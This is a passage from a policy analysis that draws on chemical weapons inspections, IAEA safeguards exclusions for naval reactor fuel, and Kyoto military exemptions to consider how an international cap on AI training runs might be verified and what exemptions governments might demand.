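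Accusations of secret testing have continued too. The United States has accused China of an explosive test at its Lop Nor site, according to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) also describes accusations of tests so small that monitors could hardly detect them. Inspectors could help settle such disputes by visiting the sites, but they cannot demand access until the treaty takes effect. An unratified training cap could likewise leave governments suspecting each other's laboratories but unable to insist on a visit.

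### Compensating laboratories under a training cap

The American bargain over the nuclear test ban suggests that a government could win over its military establishment without exempting it, by paying its laboratories to pursue the same broad purpose through permitted means. Weapons scientists had to stop test explosions but kept their jobs, their secrecy and the task of maintaining the arsenal.

Under a training cap, the compensation could not be more AI training. The treaty would forbid runs above the ceiling. A simple cap would allow funding for many more runs below it, but that funding would also build up the staff and equipment a laboratory would need to exceed the ceiling later.

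Giving the laboratories supercomputers would be much riskier than it was in the 1990s. ASCI Red could not produce the nuclear explosions that the test ban prohibited, whereas a machine the size of Solstice could quickly switch from simulating warheads to training a model past the strictest proposed ceiling. A government could offer machines poorly suited to AI, or let inspectors check how the laboratories used more capable ones, but either condition would make the offer less attractive.

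Other parts of Clinton's package would be easier to adapt to a training cap. Laboratories could study the weaknesses of existing models, develop ways to verify what chips are computing, and help intelligence agencies look for hidden clusters. If the treaty let a defence ministry keep its existing models, it could also put more effort into using them well. This work would employ many of the same people, although engineers who wanted to build the next frontier model might leave.

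The nuclear safeguard of staying ready to resume testing would be harder to copy safely for AI training. Preparing an underground test takes months at least, and satellites can watch the site. A laboratory that kept its chips connected and its training data ready might resume large runs within days. An AI version of the safeguard would therefore have to make resuming slower, for example by letting laboratories keep skilled staff and stored data but placing their chips under international seal.

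A substitute also might not meet the military's need. Stewardship was designed to preserve weapons that already worked, and simulation could plausibly replace testing for that purpose. A defence ministry that wants AI to keep improving would not be satisfied with maintaining last year's model, particularly if it suspected that a rival was still training. It might accept this limit if inspectors could show that the rival had stopped too.

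There would also be more recipients. Three laboratories under one department designed America's nuclear weapons, but private companies train most of the models that the Pentagon uses. Research grants might satisfy a national laboratory but would hardly replace a company's expected sales. The Senate's 1999 vote suggests that payments should come early, because senators would have more reason to trust the substitute if the laboratories had shown that it worked before the treaty reached them.

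## Inspection limits the United States kept under the chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards agreements

The chemical weapons and nuclear safeguards agreements have brought foreign inspectors into the United States, though inspectors cannot demand entry to American laboratories under the nuclear test ban, which is not in force. Washington accepted both agreements but kept the power to turn inspectors away from sites it considered too secret. A government could demand the same power under a training cap.

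The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, prohibits its members from developing, making, storing or using chemical weapons. It has no exemption for armies, the main owners of such weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague, regularly visits the military and industrial sites that members declare.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

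Any member can also ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection, which is a search of a site in another member's territory, whether or not that member declared it. The search goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, according to Tucker's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001). The accused state therefore cannot block it alone, whereas the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the United States or China veto a search of its own bases.

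The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex, which appears in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets time limits for challenge inspections. Except for those on notice and the length of the search, the limits start when the inspectors arrive in the country.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| OPCW tells the host which site it will inspect | at least 12 hours before arrival |
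| Host starts recording the vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours |
| Host accepts the requested boundary or proposes another | 24 hours |
| Host brings the inspectors to the boundary | 36 hours |
| Host lets the inspectors inside | 108 hours |
| Inspectors complete the search | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

A host country can keep inspectors outside for about five days after learning which site they want to see. It can use some of that time to argue about the boundary, but any alternative it proposes must include the whole area the accuser asked for. Meanwhile, the inspectors may film the exits, check departing vehicles, and take air and soil samples around the edge. They may not search people or private cars leaving the site.

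Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see. Under the rules for managed access, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals are present. It may also limit inspectors to a few buildings that they choose at random, or admit only one inspector to a sensitive room.

Managed access allows a military considerable secrecy but does not let it refuse the whole inspection. Whenever the host hides something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item has no prohibited purpose. It could, for example, lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may take the measures it needs to protect national security, but it may not use that right to conceal a violation. The inspectors' report must assess how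 much access and cooperation they received.

### The Senate's conditions and the president's power to refuse

The US Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997, by 74 votes to 26. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, welcomed the vote and promised to carry out the resolution's 28 conditions. The resolution had reached the Senate floor with 33 conditions, 28 of which the White House had already accepted, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

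Several of the Senate's conditions affected inspections. Condition 18 required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad (U.S. Senate, 1997), and President Clinton gave that assurance (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997). Amy Smithson explained in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) that inspectors carry their own equipment and would rarely need an outside laboratory. But if a result were disputed, detailed analysis at an OPCW-certified laboratory might be the best way to find out whether a country had cheated.

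Condition 28 applied the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches: if the owner of a site refused a challenge inspection, the government would need a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. This would matter little at a federal laboratory, where the government can consent for itself, but could matter a great deal at a private data centre. Under a training cap, the best evidence against an American company might come from a foreign intelligence service that was unwilling to disclose it to an American court.

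The senators were much more supportive of inspections abroad. Condition 13 requires the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently if persuasive information shows that another member is violating the convention in a way that threatens American security.

The United States added the power to refuse an inspection later, in the law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention domestically. Section 6727 of title 22 of the U.S. Code, enacted in October 1998, lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility simply by determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The section does not require the president to prove the threat or offer the inspectors other evidence. It is in effect a self-judging exception, but it appears in American law, not in the treaty.

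The Senate Judiciary Committee had added the refusal power and a ban on exporting samples to the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Supporters of the convention hoped to revise these provisions before the bill became law, but Congress put the bill unchanged into a large spending act.

Both provisions were officially meant to protect military secrets and confidential business information. Yet according to Smithson, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the convention's own inspection rules because those rules already protected such information. If she is right, the refusal power did more to satisfy sceptics in Congress than to meet a military need. Tucker describes the resulting law as part of the Clinton administration's deal with Senate leaders to get the convention ratified.

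### What the refusal power did to the convention

No president has publicly used the power. Presidents must report to Congress every year on inspections under the convention, but part of each report is classified, so a refusal might not become public. Presidents have also had little chance to use the power, because no member requested a challenge inspection during the convention's first four years, and no request since then is publicly known.

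Smithson argued before the law passed that a power to refuse inspections on security grounds would contradict the American promise to accept challenge inspections anywhere and at any time. She expected other countries to use the same loophole against the United States. Three years after the law passed, Tucker called the refusal power the most damaging of three American exemptions. The other two were the ban on sending samples abroad and a sharp limit on the number of chemical plants that had to make declarations and accept routine inspections. He reported that India and Russia had taken steps to copy the American provisions. He also warned that if Iran refused an inspection on security grounds, Washington would be in a weak position to object.

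It is hard to tell how much the refusal power contributed to the lack of challenge inspections. The United States publicly accused Iran of continuing to make chemical weapons but never requested a search. Tucker suggests that the United States may have wanted to protect its intelligence sources, or feared that Iran would demand a search of an American site in return. Either concern could have deterred a request even without the 1998 law. He also reports that China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia wanted governments to exhaust other forms of consultation before requesting a search, although the convention does not require this.

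The same reluctance appeared in Syria. American, British and French forces struck sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker, a disarmament specialist at the environmental group Green Cross, asked why the United States had not first used a challenge inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. Governments under a training cap might also turn to force if they thought inspections were useless.

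The best-documented harm involved routine inspections. The United States declared its chemical plants three years late, partly because Congress was slow to pass the 1998 implementing law, so European companies had to host most of the early industrial inspections. In 1999 European governments refused further inspections until Washington complied. Iran, which was also late, could cite the American delay. When inspections of American plants began, U.S. officials drew the inspection boundaries so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm that prohibited chemicals were absent. The OPCW responded by repeatedly inspecting the same companies, which Tucker describes as retaliation.

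Other hosts also became more restrictive. Members approved procedures that let a host keep an inspector's recording device by claiming that it still held unrelated data. Inspectors at industrial sites had to let officials copy their notebooks and laptops before they left. None of this required a formal refusal. An inspection system can evidently lose much of its value through many small disputes over access, which are harder for other governments to punish than one open refusal.

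Still, the convention achieved a great deal despite the American exemptions. By early 2001 it had 143 members, four of which had declared almost 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents in total. Two of those four, India and South Korea, had denied for years that they had any. Inspectors were also continuously present at the plants where American forces destroyed their chemical weapons, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific and at Tooele in Utah. An army can therefore accept resident foreign inspectors, at least when it has decided to give up the weapons they are watching. It would probably be less willing to accept them at a laboratory whose work it still valued.

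### The national security exclusion in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept these checks, which are called safeguards, but the United States does not have to. It has still offered most of its civilian facilities for inspection since 1967, as Bush reminded the Senate (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 2002), but has excluded those of direct significance to national security.

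After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA's members agreed on a Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. States without nuclear weapons adopt it voluntarily. The United States signed its own version in 1998, which differs from the model by including a national security exclusion, according to a report from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The exclusion, in Article 1.b, lets the government withhold any activity of direct national security significance, along with related locations and information. The United States has "sole discretion" over when to use it, according to the Arms Control Association.

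The government can use the exclusion at two stages. Before sending its declaration to the IAEA, it removes anything officials consider too sensitive. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, planned an electronic system that would let other agencies search companies' reports for sensitive activities. If inspectors later ask to visit a place, the government can refuse. In 2004 Mark Esper, then a Pentagon official, said the United States could deny them access "anytime, anyplace", according to Arms Control Today. If the government lets them in, it can use managed access to limit what they do there.

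The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) recommended consent with two conditions and eight understandings, and the full Senate agreed on 31 March 2004. To make sure the exclusion and managed access would work, the Senate required the president, under the first condition, to certify that rules for using them would be in force within 180 days of ratification. Congress also had to pass an implementing law, and the protocol did not take effect until January 2009.

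Because the United States could exclude whatever it liked from inspection, inspectors were never likely to find much there. Richard Lugar, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told colleagues that the administration considered an inspection very unlikely, according to a committee statement. The safeguards protocol was mainly meant to influence other countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, told senators in *Oral Statement by Linton Brooks* (2004) that American ratification would help persuade every state to accept the protocol, which would make it easier to investigate undeclared nuclear work in states without nuclear weapons. Congress later wrote in *22 USC 8101* that the protocol would open American civilian nuclear activities to the same inspections as those of states without nuclear weapons.

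That claim is fair for a commercial fuel plant that the government chooses to declare. It has little bearing on military work, where other states accept a burden that the United States does not. China's protocol had already taken effect in 2002, so the United States was not the first nuclear power to set an example. The American example may still have made it easier for some governments to accept inspectors, but they had other reasons to join, and its effect is difficult to isolate.

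The exclusion is also a poor model for a training cap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so when it turns inspectors away from a weapons plant, it hides an activity that the treaty permits. A cap on everyone's training would forbid a large run in a weapons laboratory as well as in a company, so turning inspectors away could hide a violation. The chemical convention is the closer comparison because it also binds every member's armed forces.

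The safeguards exclusion has one advantage over the refusal power in the chemical weapons law. The IAEA accepted it in the text of the protocol, so other governments knew from the start what the United States was offering. Congress added the chemical refusal power on its own, after other countries had joined a convention that contained no such right. A negotiator who expects Congress to demand secrecy would do better to negotiate the limits into the treaty, so that other states can ask for something in return.

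### What inspectors would need to learn about a cluster

Six of the eight AI governance proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, and seven include on-site inspectors. But the chemical weapons rules would need considerable changes to suit a classified cluster, because they let a host cover its computers and log them off. That is reasonable when inspectors are looking for nerve gas, but inspectors checking compliance with a training cap would need to examine the computers themselves.

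A five-day delay would also do much more harm at an AI laboratory than at a chemical plant. A chemical plant is hard to move and may leave traces in the soil. A laboratory could delete its records in minutes, and an employee could carry a model's parameters past the inspectors on a drive, since the chemical rules do not allow searches of people who leave. Inspectors would need records that the laboratory had sealed beforehand, or equipment that stayed on the site between visits.

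They would need to know only some of what the machine did. The table below separates the facts needed to confirm that no run passed the ceiling from those a host could reasonably withhold.

| Inspectors would need to know | The laboratory could withhold |
|---|---|
| how many AI chips it has and how fast they are | the design of unrelated equipment |
| whether cables link them to other clusters | the messages that pass through the cables |
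| how many chips each job used, and for how long | who ordered the job and why |
| whether the job trained a model | the code and results of other jobs, such as warhead simulations |
| which jobs trained the same model, and which earlier model it started from | the training data and what the finished model can do |

The last row matters because a laboratory could split one large run into many small jobs, each far below the ceiling.

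How much inspectors would need to see depends on the cap. Lux, the supercomputer at Oak Ridge with the capacity of about 10,000 H100s, would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Under a cap at that level, inspectors could check its chips and cables for years without examining its work. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, Lux could exceed the limit in three days, so inspectors would need to know far more about what it was doing. Armed forces would therefore have the least secrecy under the strictest proposals.

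### Checking the work without reading it

An electricity meter would give inspectors some information without revealing any code. Koopmanschap and Barten equate about 10,000 H100-equivalents with 10 megawatts. At 40% utilisation, 10^24 FLOP would require about 700 megawatt-hours. If a laboratory's whole cluster had used less than that since the last visit, it could hardly have trained a new model past the ceiling. Inspectors would have to set a lower threshold for more efficient chips or for 8-bit arithmetic.

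The power meter would be of little help at a busy weapons laboratory, because a large simulation can also use a lot of power. Inspectors could add sensors to the network cables. Chips exchange model updates in a regular pattern during training, and this pattern might distinguish training from a simulation. But the network traffic might also reveal something about a warhead calculation, so the host would want to limit how much detail the sensors recorded.

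A laboratory could avoid some of these checks by dividing its cluster into small groups joined only by slow connections. If Lux became 20 groups of 500 H100-equivalents, a single group would need nearly two months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any data. But once the cluster was divided, scientists could no longer run one large simulation across the whole machine, which may be what the laboratory bought it for.

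Rerunning part of the declared work would provide stronger evidence. The laboratory would keep a record of each job and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but doesn't reveal its contents. At the next visit, inspectors would choose some segments at random, and a computer inside the laboratory would rerun them and check that the results matched the record. The computer could report only whether the record was accurate and whether the segment had trained a large model. This resembles the chemical test that shows inspectors only whether a listed substance is present.

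Suppose inspectors visited Lux every 90 days and the laboratory had spent three of those days on a prohibited run. If the inspectors chose 10 segments at random, they would have a 29% chance of finding part of that run. With 100 segments, the chance would rise to 97%. This assumes that the records covered all the machine's time and that a single segment was enough to expose the run. Meters and cameras would help check the first assumption, because they could show that the chips had been busy during hours the laboratory had recorded as idle.

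Three of the eight proposals include rerunning, and four include cryptographic proof of training, which would let a developer prove facts about a run without revealing the details. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors, cameras, meters, controls on the chips and reruns would together be enough to police a monitored site. But they consider only whether the methods are technically feasible, not the legal and political objections that dominated the chemical weapons case. They also leave open whether equipment outside the chips could cover every type of chip that lacks its own security features.

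The two sides would also have to trust the computer that did the checking. Inspectors might suspect that a computer supplied by the host would approve anything, while the host might suspect that one brought by the inspectors contained a hidden transmitter. In chemistry, inspectors can settle such doubts by sending a sample to an independent laboratory abroad, but the Senate would not allow samples to leave the United States. It would be much more reluctant to let a classified training record leave. The checking computer would therefore have to stay in the host's laboratory, probably under seals from both sides, and experts from both would need to take apart identical machines to look for tampering.

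Under the 1998 chemical weapons law, a facility could keep operating even if the president refused inspectors any access. A cap could instead include the switch-off rule that Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors could confirm fairly easily that the host had obeyed it, because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, as Koopmanschap and Barten note.

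## Naval reactors and the military exclusion in nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), even members without nuclear weapons may take uranium out of normal inspection to fuel a submarine, because the treaty forbids them to make nuclear explosives but not to use nuclear energy for other military purposes. Negotiators of a training cap could similarly let government compute leave inspection for permitted work while still holding it to the cap.

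The clause on submarine fuel is more than 50 years old, but no country has yet completed an arrangement under it, so the only evidence about how it works comes from plans and negotiations.

### Why submarine fuel can leave safeguards

*Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew, 2023) explains that the exclusion follows from the wording of two NPT articles. Article II forbids members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them or any other nuclear explosive device, but a submarine reactor is not an explosive device. Article III requires those members to accept safeguards on nuclear material in all their "peaceful nuclear activities". Powering a warship is not a peaceful activity, so the article does not require safeguards on the fuel.

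The treaty also does not limit how highly a navy may enrich its fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. A navy may therefore use uranium that is also suitable for a bomb.

After the NPT took effect in 1970, an IAEA committee negotiated a model for the safeguards agreements that members would sign. The agency published it as INFCIRC/153, or *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 14 sets out what a state must do before it uses nuclear material for a military purpose that the NPT permits. This provision is Article 14 in the Australian and South Korean agreements and Article 13 in Brazil's.

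The IAEA's director general had proposed that the 35-member Board of Governors approve each arrangement. The committee rejected this. Some members argued that since the NPT allowed the use, no government should be able to block an arrangement because it disliked the purpose. The director general may consult the Board, but paragraph 14 does not require it.

### The conditions in paragraph 14

According to the text reproduced by FAS, an American research group, a state must first tell the IAEA about the military activity. It must also make clear that this use of the material will not break an earlier promise to use it only for peaceful purposes. A country that sells uranium can demand such a promise, and the buyer's navy then cannot use that uranium as fuel.

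The state must also make clear that it will not use the material for nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives while safeguards are suspended. The ban on explosives therefore still applies, and only the usual checks on compliance stop.

The state and the IAEA then make an arrangement specifying, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. Until then, the state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material, and of any exports of it.

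The agency has to agree to each arrangement, and must do so as promptly as possible, but its agreement covers only timing, procedures and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. Inspectors can therefore insist on knowing how much uranium the navy has taken, but they cannot insist on learning how the reactor works.

Paragraph 14 is stricter than a self-judging exception because it always requires notice. It is weaker than managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention because it does not require the navy to show by other means that the fuel is still in the submarine. The time limit may not restrict a navy much, since some reactors carry enough fuel for the whole life of the vessel.

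### Canada, Brazil, Australia and South Korea

Canada nearly became the first country to use the exclusion. In 1987 its government announced plans to buy 10 to 12 nuclear-powered submarines, and Britain and France competed to supply the design. The government cancelled the purchase in its 1989 budget, before the IAEA had to decide what an arrangement would contain. Tariq Rauf, a safeguards expert who co-wrote a 1988 study of nuclear submarines and weapons proliferation, still opposes the exclusion.

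Three other countries now want to use it.

| Country | Planned fuel | Source of the reactor | Talks with the IAEA in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | weapons-grade uranium | United States and United Kingdom | continuing |
| Brazil | low-enriched uranium | Brazil | continuing |
| South Korea | low-enriched uranium, up to 20% | South Korea | first formal technical meeting in October |

Brazil has been developing a nuclear-powered submarine for many years. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, reports that Brazil relies mainly on its own technology, with some German help on enrichment and French help on building the hull. Its safeguards agreement also involves Argentina and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection agency, so Brazil cannot settle the "special procedures" for its submarine fuel with the IAEA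 alone. According to Rauf, Brazil's talks on the procedures seem to have made more early progress than Australia's, but other governments still do not have a clear understanding of the procedures.

Australia's programme is more controversial because two nuclear-armed states will supply weapons-grade uranium to a country without nuclear weapons. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced their partnership, AUKUS, in September 2021. Australia plans to acquire eight submarines, beginning with American Virginia-class vessels in the early 2030s. The first submarine built in Australia should enter service in the early 2040s.

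The reactors will arrive as complete, welded units that never need refuelling, and Australia has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. These conditions would make it harder to divert fuel to a bomb, but Rauf asks whether a later Australian government could reverse the promises. He expects the three countries' programmes to put several thousand kilograms of uranium outside safeguards. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so a thousand kilograms of it would be enough for 40.

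Australia has already accepted some checks. It gave the IAEA early design information in March 2023, and two months later inspectors visited a naval base and the planned construction site, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024). Australia and the IAEA were then discussing how inspectors would verify the fuel before it left safeguards, how long the suspension would last and when normal checks would resume. They were also considering voluntary measures beyond what paragraph 14 requires.

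They met again in Australia in March 2026 to discuss the new submarine facilities, according to the Australian Permanent Mission in Vienna. The arrangement was still unfinished in November 2026, five years after the AUKUS announcement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA 'satisfied with the level of engagement' in first report* confirms that no country had concluded such an arrangement.

### The dispute over AUKUS

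China objects to both the transfer of weapons-grade uranium and the IAEA's handling of it, and has repeatedly put AUKUS on the agenda of the agency's Board of Governors. In 2022 the AUKUS partners complained that several governments wanted the IAEA to suspend its talks with Australia until members had created a separate forum for the subject (*Statement by the AUKUS Partners to the IAEA Board of Governors*, Defense-Aerospace, 2022).

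China has since made the same argument about South Korea. On 18 November 2026 its ambassador, Li Song, told the Board that the Board and all member states should decide how the agency monitors South Korea's submarine fuel. According to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*, he argued that technical talks between Seoul and the agency were not enough. China has a strategic reason to object, because both countries are American allies whose submarines could operate against its navy.

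Indonesia has no comparable rivalry with Australia. In a paper for the NPT's 2022 review conference, it warned that transferring nuclear material and technology for military purposes would increase the risk of proliferation and could have catastrophic humanitarian and environmental consequences. Indonesian officials also called the lack of detailed rules for naval reactors a gap that members ought to fill.

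The AUKUS partners reply that the drafters foresaw naval reactors and wrote paragraph 14 for them. They argue in the FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) that the NPT allows the transfer of material at any level of enrichment, provided that it is not for weapons and the states meet their safeguards obligations. They also insist that every member may negotiate with the IAEA in confidence, and they call China's agenda item politically motivated.

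The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has taken a similar legal position. The IAEA (2023) says Article 14 allows Australia to use nuclear material for submarine propulsion if it makes an arrangement with the agency. In June 2026, Grossi said a solid agreement with South Korea should ease any concern about proliferation there (The Korea Times, *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement*, 2026).

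Australia and its partners have the stronger case on whether the NPT permits naval reactors. The Board's role is less clear. The partners deny that anyone will bypass it, and Grossi has promised to send it the finished Australian arrangement for "appropriate action". That phrase could mean a vote on whether to approve the arrangement, or only a chance to take note of it. A vote would give the Board much of the power that the drafting committee withheld. Without one, opponents could complain but not stop the programme.

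The exclusion could be legal and still be unsafe. Australia is offering more transparency than paragraph 14 requires, but the next applicant might not. Rauf recalls that in 2004 the IAEA criticised South Korea for failing to report experiments with uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. The agency has given the country a clean assessment every year since 2007, but paragraph 14 does not require an applicant to have a good record.

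Each side therefore cares about the precedent. According to Rauf, the AUKUS partners first claimed that they would set the highest standard for all members, then said after China and others objected that their standard would apply only to their own programme. Later applicants will probably cite that standard anyway. Mayhew expects other governments to measure future arrangements against the first, though the details could differ considerably depending on the fuel and the supplier.

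Negotiators could avoid some of this trouble by writing the reporting rules and the inspectorate's powers into the treaty that sets the cap. Otherwise, the first government to seek an exemption would help write the rules for everyone else, probably while its rivals accused it of cheating.

### Equal rights that few countries can use

Every member without nuclear weapons has a version of paragraph 14 in its comprehensive safeguards agreement, so Ghana has the same legal right as Australia to fuel a submarine with uranium. In practice, a country needs a navy that can operate one, a great deal of money, and either its own nuclear industry or an ally willing to supply fuel. Only a handful of countries have ever made serious plans to build or acquire one.

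The supplier of nuclear material can be as important as the treaty. A South Korean official told Korea JoongAng Daily that Washington would not provide the material if Seoul's consultations with the IAEA went badly, which gives South Korea a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors. As a supplier, the United States can also help one country use the exclusion and refuse another, even though both have the same legal right to it.

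Equal wording still has some value, because all users must give notice and report the quantity of material, and a country that can't use the exclusion today might be able to in 30 years. But this does little to answer the discrimination objection, because a government that gains nothing from the exclusion still has neighbours that do.

Under a training cap, the number of countries able to use such a clause would depend on how high the ceiling was set. With a low ceiling, many defence ministries could use the clause, which would make it fairer in practice than the submarine exclusion, but there would also be many more places where someone could break the cap without inspectors seeing it. With a high ceiling, states without large clusters would have much the same complaint as states without nuclear submarines.

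Chip suppliers could also set conditions on sales, as uranium suppliers do now. The United States could refuse to sell chips for a foreign military cluster until the buyer had an arrangement with the inspectorate. This would put pressure on most countries, but not on the United States.

### What a similar clause would require of exempt compute

A clause modelled on paragraph 14 would exempt government compute from inspection but not from the cap. An armed force could use the exempt chips to simulate warheads, run existing models on secret data, or train models below the cap, and the inspectorate would have no right to judge whether the work was wise.

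| Condition for nuclear material | Equivalent for government compute |
|---|---|
| Tell the IAEA about the military activity | Tell the inspectorate before the chips leave inspection |
| Confirm that the use breaks no promise of peaceful use | Confirm that the seller did not restrict the chips to civilian work |
| Rule out making nuclear explosives | Rule out training above the ceiling |
| Specify the period or circumstances of the suspension | Set a date or event that ends the exemption |
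| Report the total quantity, composition and exports | Report the number and type of exempt chips, and any transfers |
| Restore safeguards when the material returns to peaceful use | Resume inspection when the chips return to civilian use |

Many military agencies would probably prefer these terms to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because the terms would require them to disclose their hardware but not their code or training data.

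Under a safeguards rule, Australia must give the IAEA design information as soon as it decides to build a new nuclear facility. Negotiators could add a similar rule for exempt data centres. Even the fastest construction has taken about four months, so other states would have time to ask questions before the chips were running.

### Why a government cannot hand back a trained model

The clause works for uranium partly because inspectors can measure how much goes into a reactor and compare it with how much comes out, after allowing for the fuel the reactor has consumed. Missing uranium would be evidence of a violation, although inspectors might wait decades for the final measurement if the reactor is sealed.

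Chips would provide no such evidence. A laboratory could train a prohibited model on its 10,000 exempt chips and then return all of them in perfect condition, so an accurate count by inspectors would not reveal the violation.

A model trained during an exempt period would also remain after the chips returned to inspection. Uranium used in a bomb can't also fuel a submarine, but a government can copy a model and keep the original. It could delete one copy in front of inspectors and hide another on a drive. Restoring inspection would therefore protect against future training but would not undo a past violation.

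Cheating would also be quicker with a military computing cluster than with a naval reactor. To divert fuel from a sealed reactor, a navy would have to take the submarine out of service, cut into the power unit, process the fuel and build a weapon, and other states might notice and respond. An operator could switch a cluster from a warhead simulation to a prohibited training run within minutes, and nobody outside the building would see any difference.

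The quantity of uranium limits how many bombs a state could make from it, however long the state keeps it, whereas a fixed number of chips can do more training the longer they run. A cap would therefore need to restrict the number of exempt chips and the length of the exemption together.

At 40% utilisation, 100 H100-equivalents would take about 290 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the strictest proposed ceiling. An inspectorate could therefore go six months without inspecting such a cluster and be fairly confident that it had not trained a new model past that ceiling, with some allowance for faster arithmetic. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach the ceiling in less than three days.

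As with a yearly allowance, a laboratory could spread one large run over several exempt periods, so the treaty would have to count the total computing time across those periods or require the laboratory to show that it was not continuing an earlier run. Under a strict ceiling, a paragraph 14 clause could therefore cover only small clusters. A laboratory that wanted to keep thousands of chips in use would have to accept some checks on the work itself, such as sealed records and reruns, which would put it back under managed access.

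## Climate and landmines in 1997: one military exemption granted, one refused

The nuclear safeguards system had a clause for submarine fuel long before any navy tried to use it. In 1997, by contrast, the Pentagon sought exemptions in two treaties that other governments were about to finish. It got part of what it wanted in the Kyoto Protocol, which limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries, but nothing in the Ottawa Convention, which banned anti-personnel landmines. The United States joined neither treaty, and both took effect without it.

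### What the Pentagon won at Kyoto

Before the December 1997 climate conference in Kyoto, the Pentagon sought an exemption for all military operations and training. No other agency or White House office supported it. The Pentagon pressed for an exclusion despite the State Department's concerns, according to the National Security Archive, an American research institute that publishes declassified documents.

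The Pentagon produced only about 1.4% of American carbon emissions, including about 0.8% from operations and training. It was willing to let a domestic trading scheme cover its buildings and ordinary vehicles. But it argued that limits on combat aircraft, weapons and exercises could harm readiness, because nobody could predict what a crisis would require.

American officials considered providing some relief through a separate decision by the conference or a statement from its chair, because either would attract less attention than a clause in the protocol and could wait until the end of the meeting. On 31 October they gave the Russian delegation a text arguing that the protocol must not create a conflict between keeping the peace and cutting emissions.

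The conference adopted the exemption on 11 December in Decision 2/CP.3. UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on Its Third Session* (1998) lists the decision under "methodological issues". Paragraph 4 restates an existing accounting guideline, under which governments leave fuel for international shipping and aviation out of their national totals and report it separately. Paragraph 5, reproduced by UNFCCC (1997), applies the same treatment to "multilateral operations pursuant to the Charter of the United Nations".

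| Military activity | Treatment of its emissions |
|---|---|
| Fuel for an international voyage or flight | outside national totals, reported separately |
| Multilateral operation under the UN Charter | outside national totals, reported separately |
| Other operations | in the total of at least one country involved |
| Training and bases at home | in the national total |

The fuel rule helped navies abroad whether they sailed alone or in a coalition. It also covered cargo ships and airliners, so the Pentagon benefited without needing a special privilege. American officials valued it partly because allies could sell fuel to American forces without using up their own emission limits. They wanted the second rule so that no country would stay out of a peacekeeping mission for fear of exceeding its limit.

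The decision does not specify who judges whether an operation is "pursuant to" the Charter. The Charter permits collective self-defence as well as missions that the Security Council approves, so a coalition could probably claim the exclusion for a war whose legality other governments disputed. Even so, the exemptions were narrower than the Pentagon wanted, according to Burkely Hermann of the National Security Archive, quoted in *National security and climate change* (2022).

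### The Senate's objections to Kyoto

Stuart Eizenstat, who had led the American delegation, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in February 1998 that it had achieved everything the military considered necessary. That could be true only of the shorter list the Pentagon accepted after its proposed blanket exemption failed to win support.

Some in Congress wanted a broader exemption. *‘Cliffhanger’ Kyoto Protocol Approved* (2012), an anonymous blog post, describes congressional observers at Kyoto as concerned that governments still had to report other defence emissions. In October 1998 Congress passed a defence law with a much broader exemption, which stated that the protocol could not restrict the training or operations of American forces.

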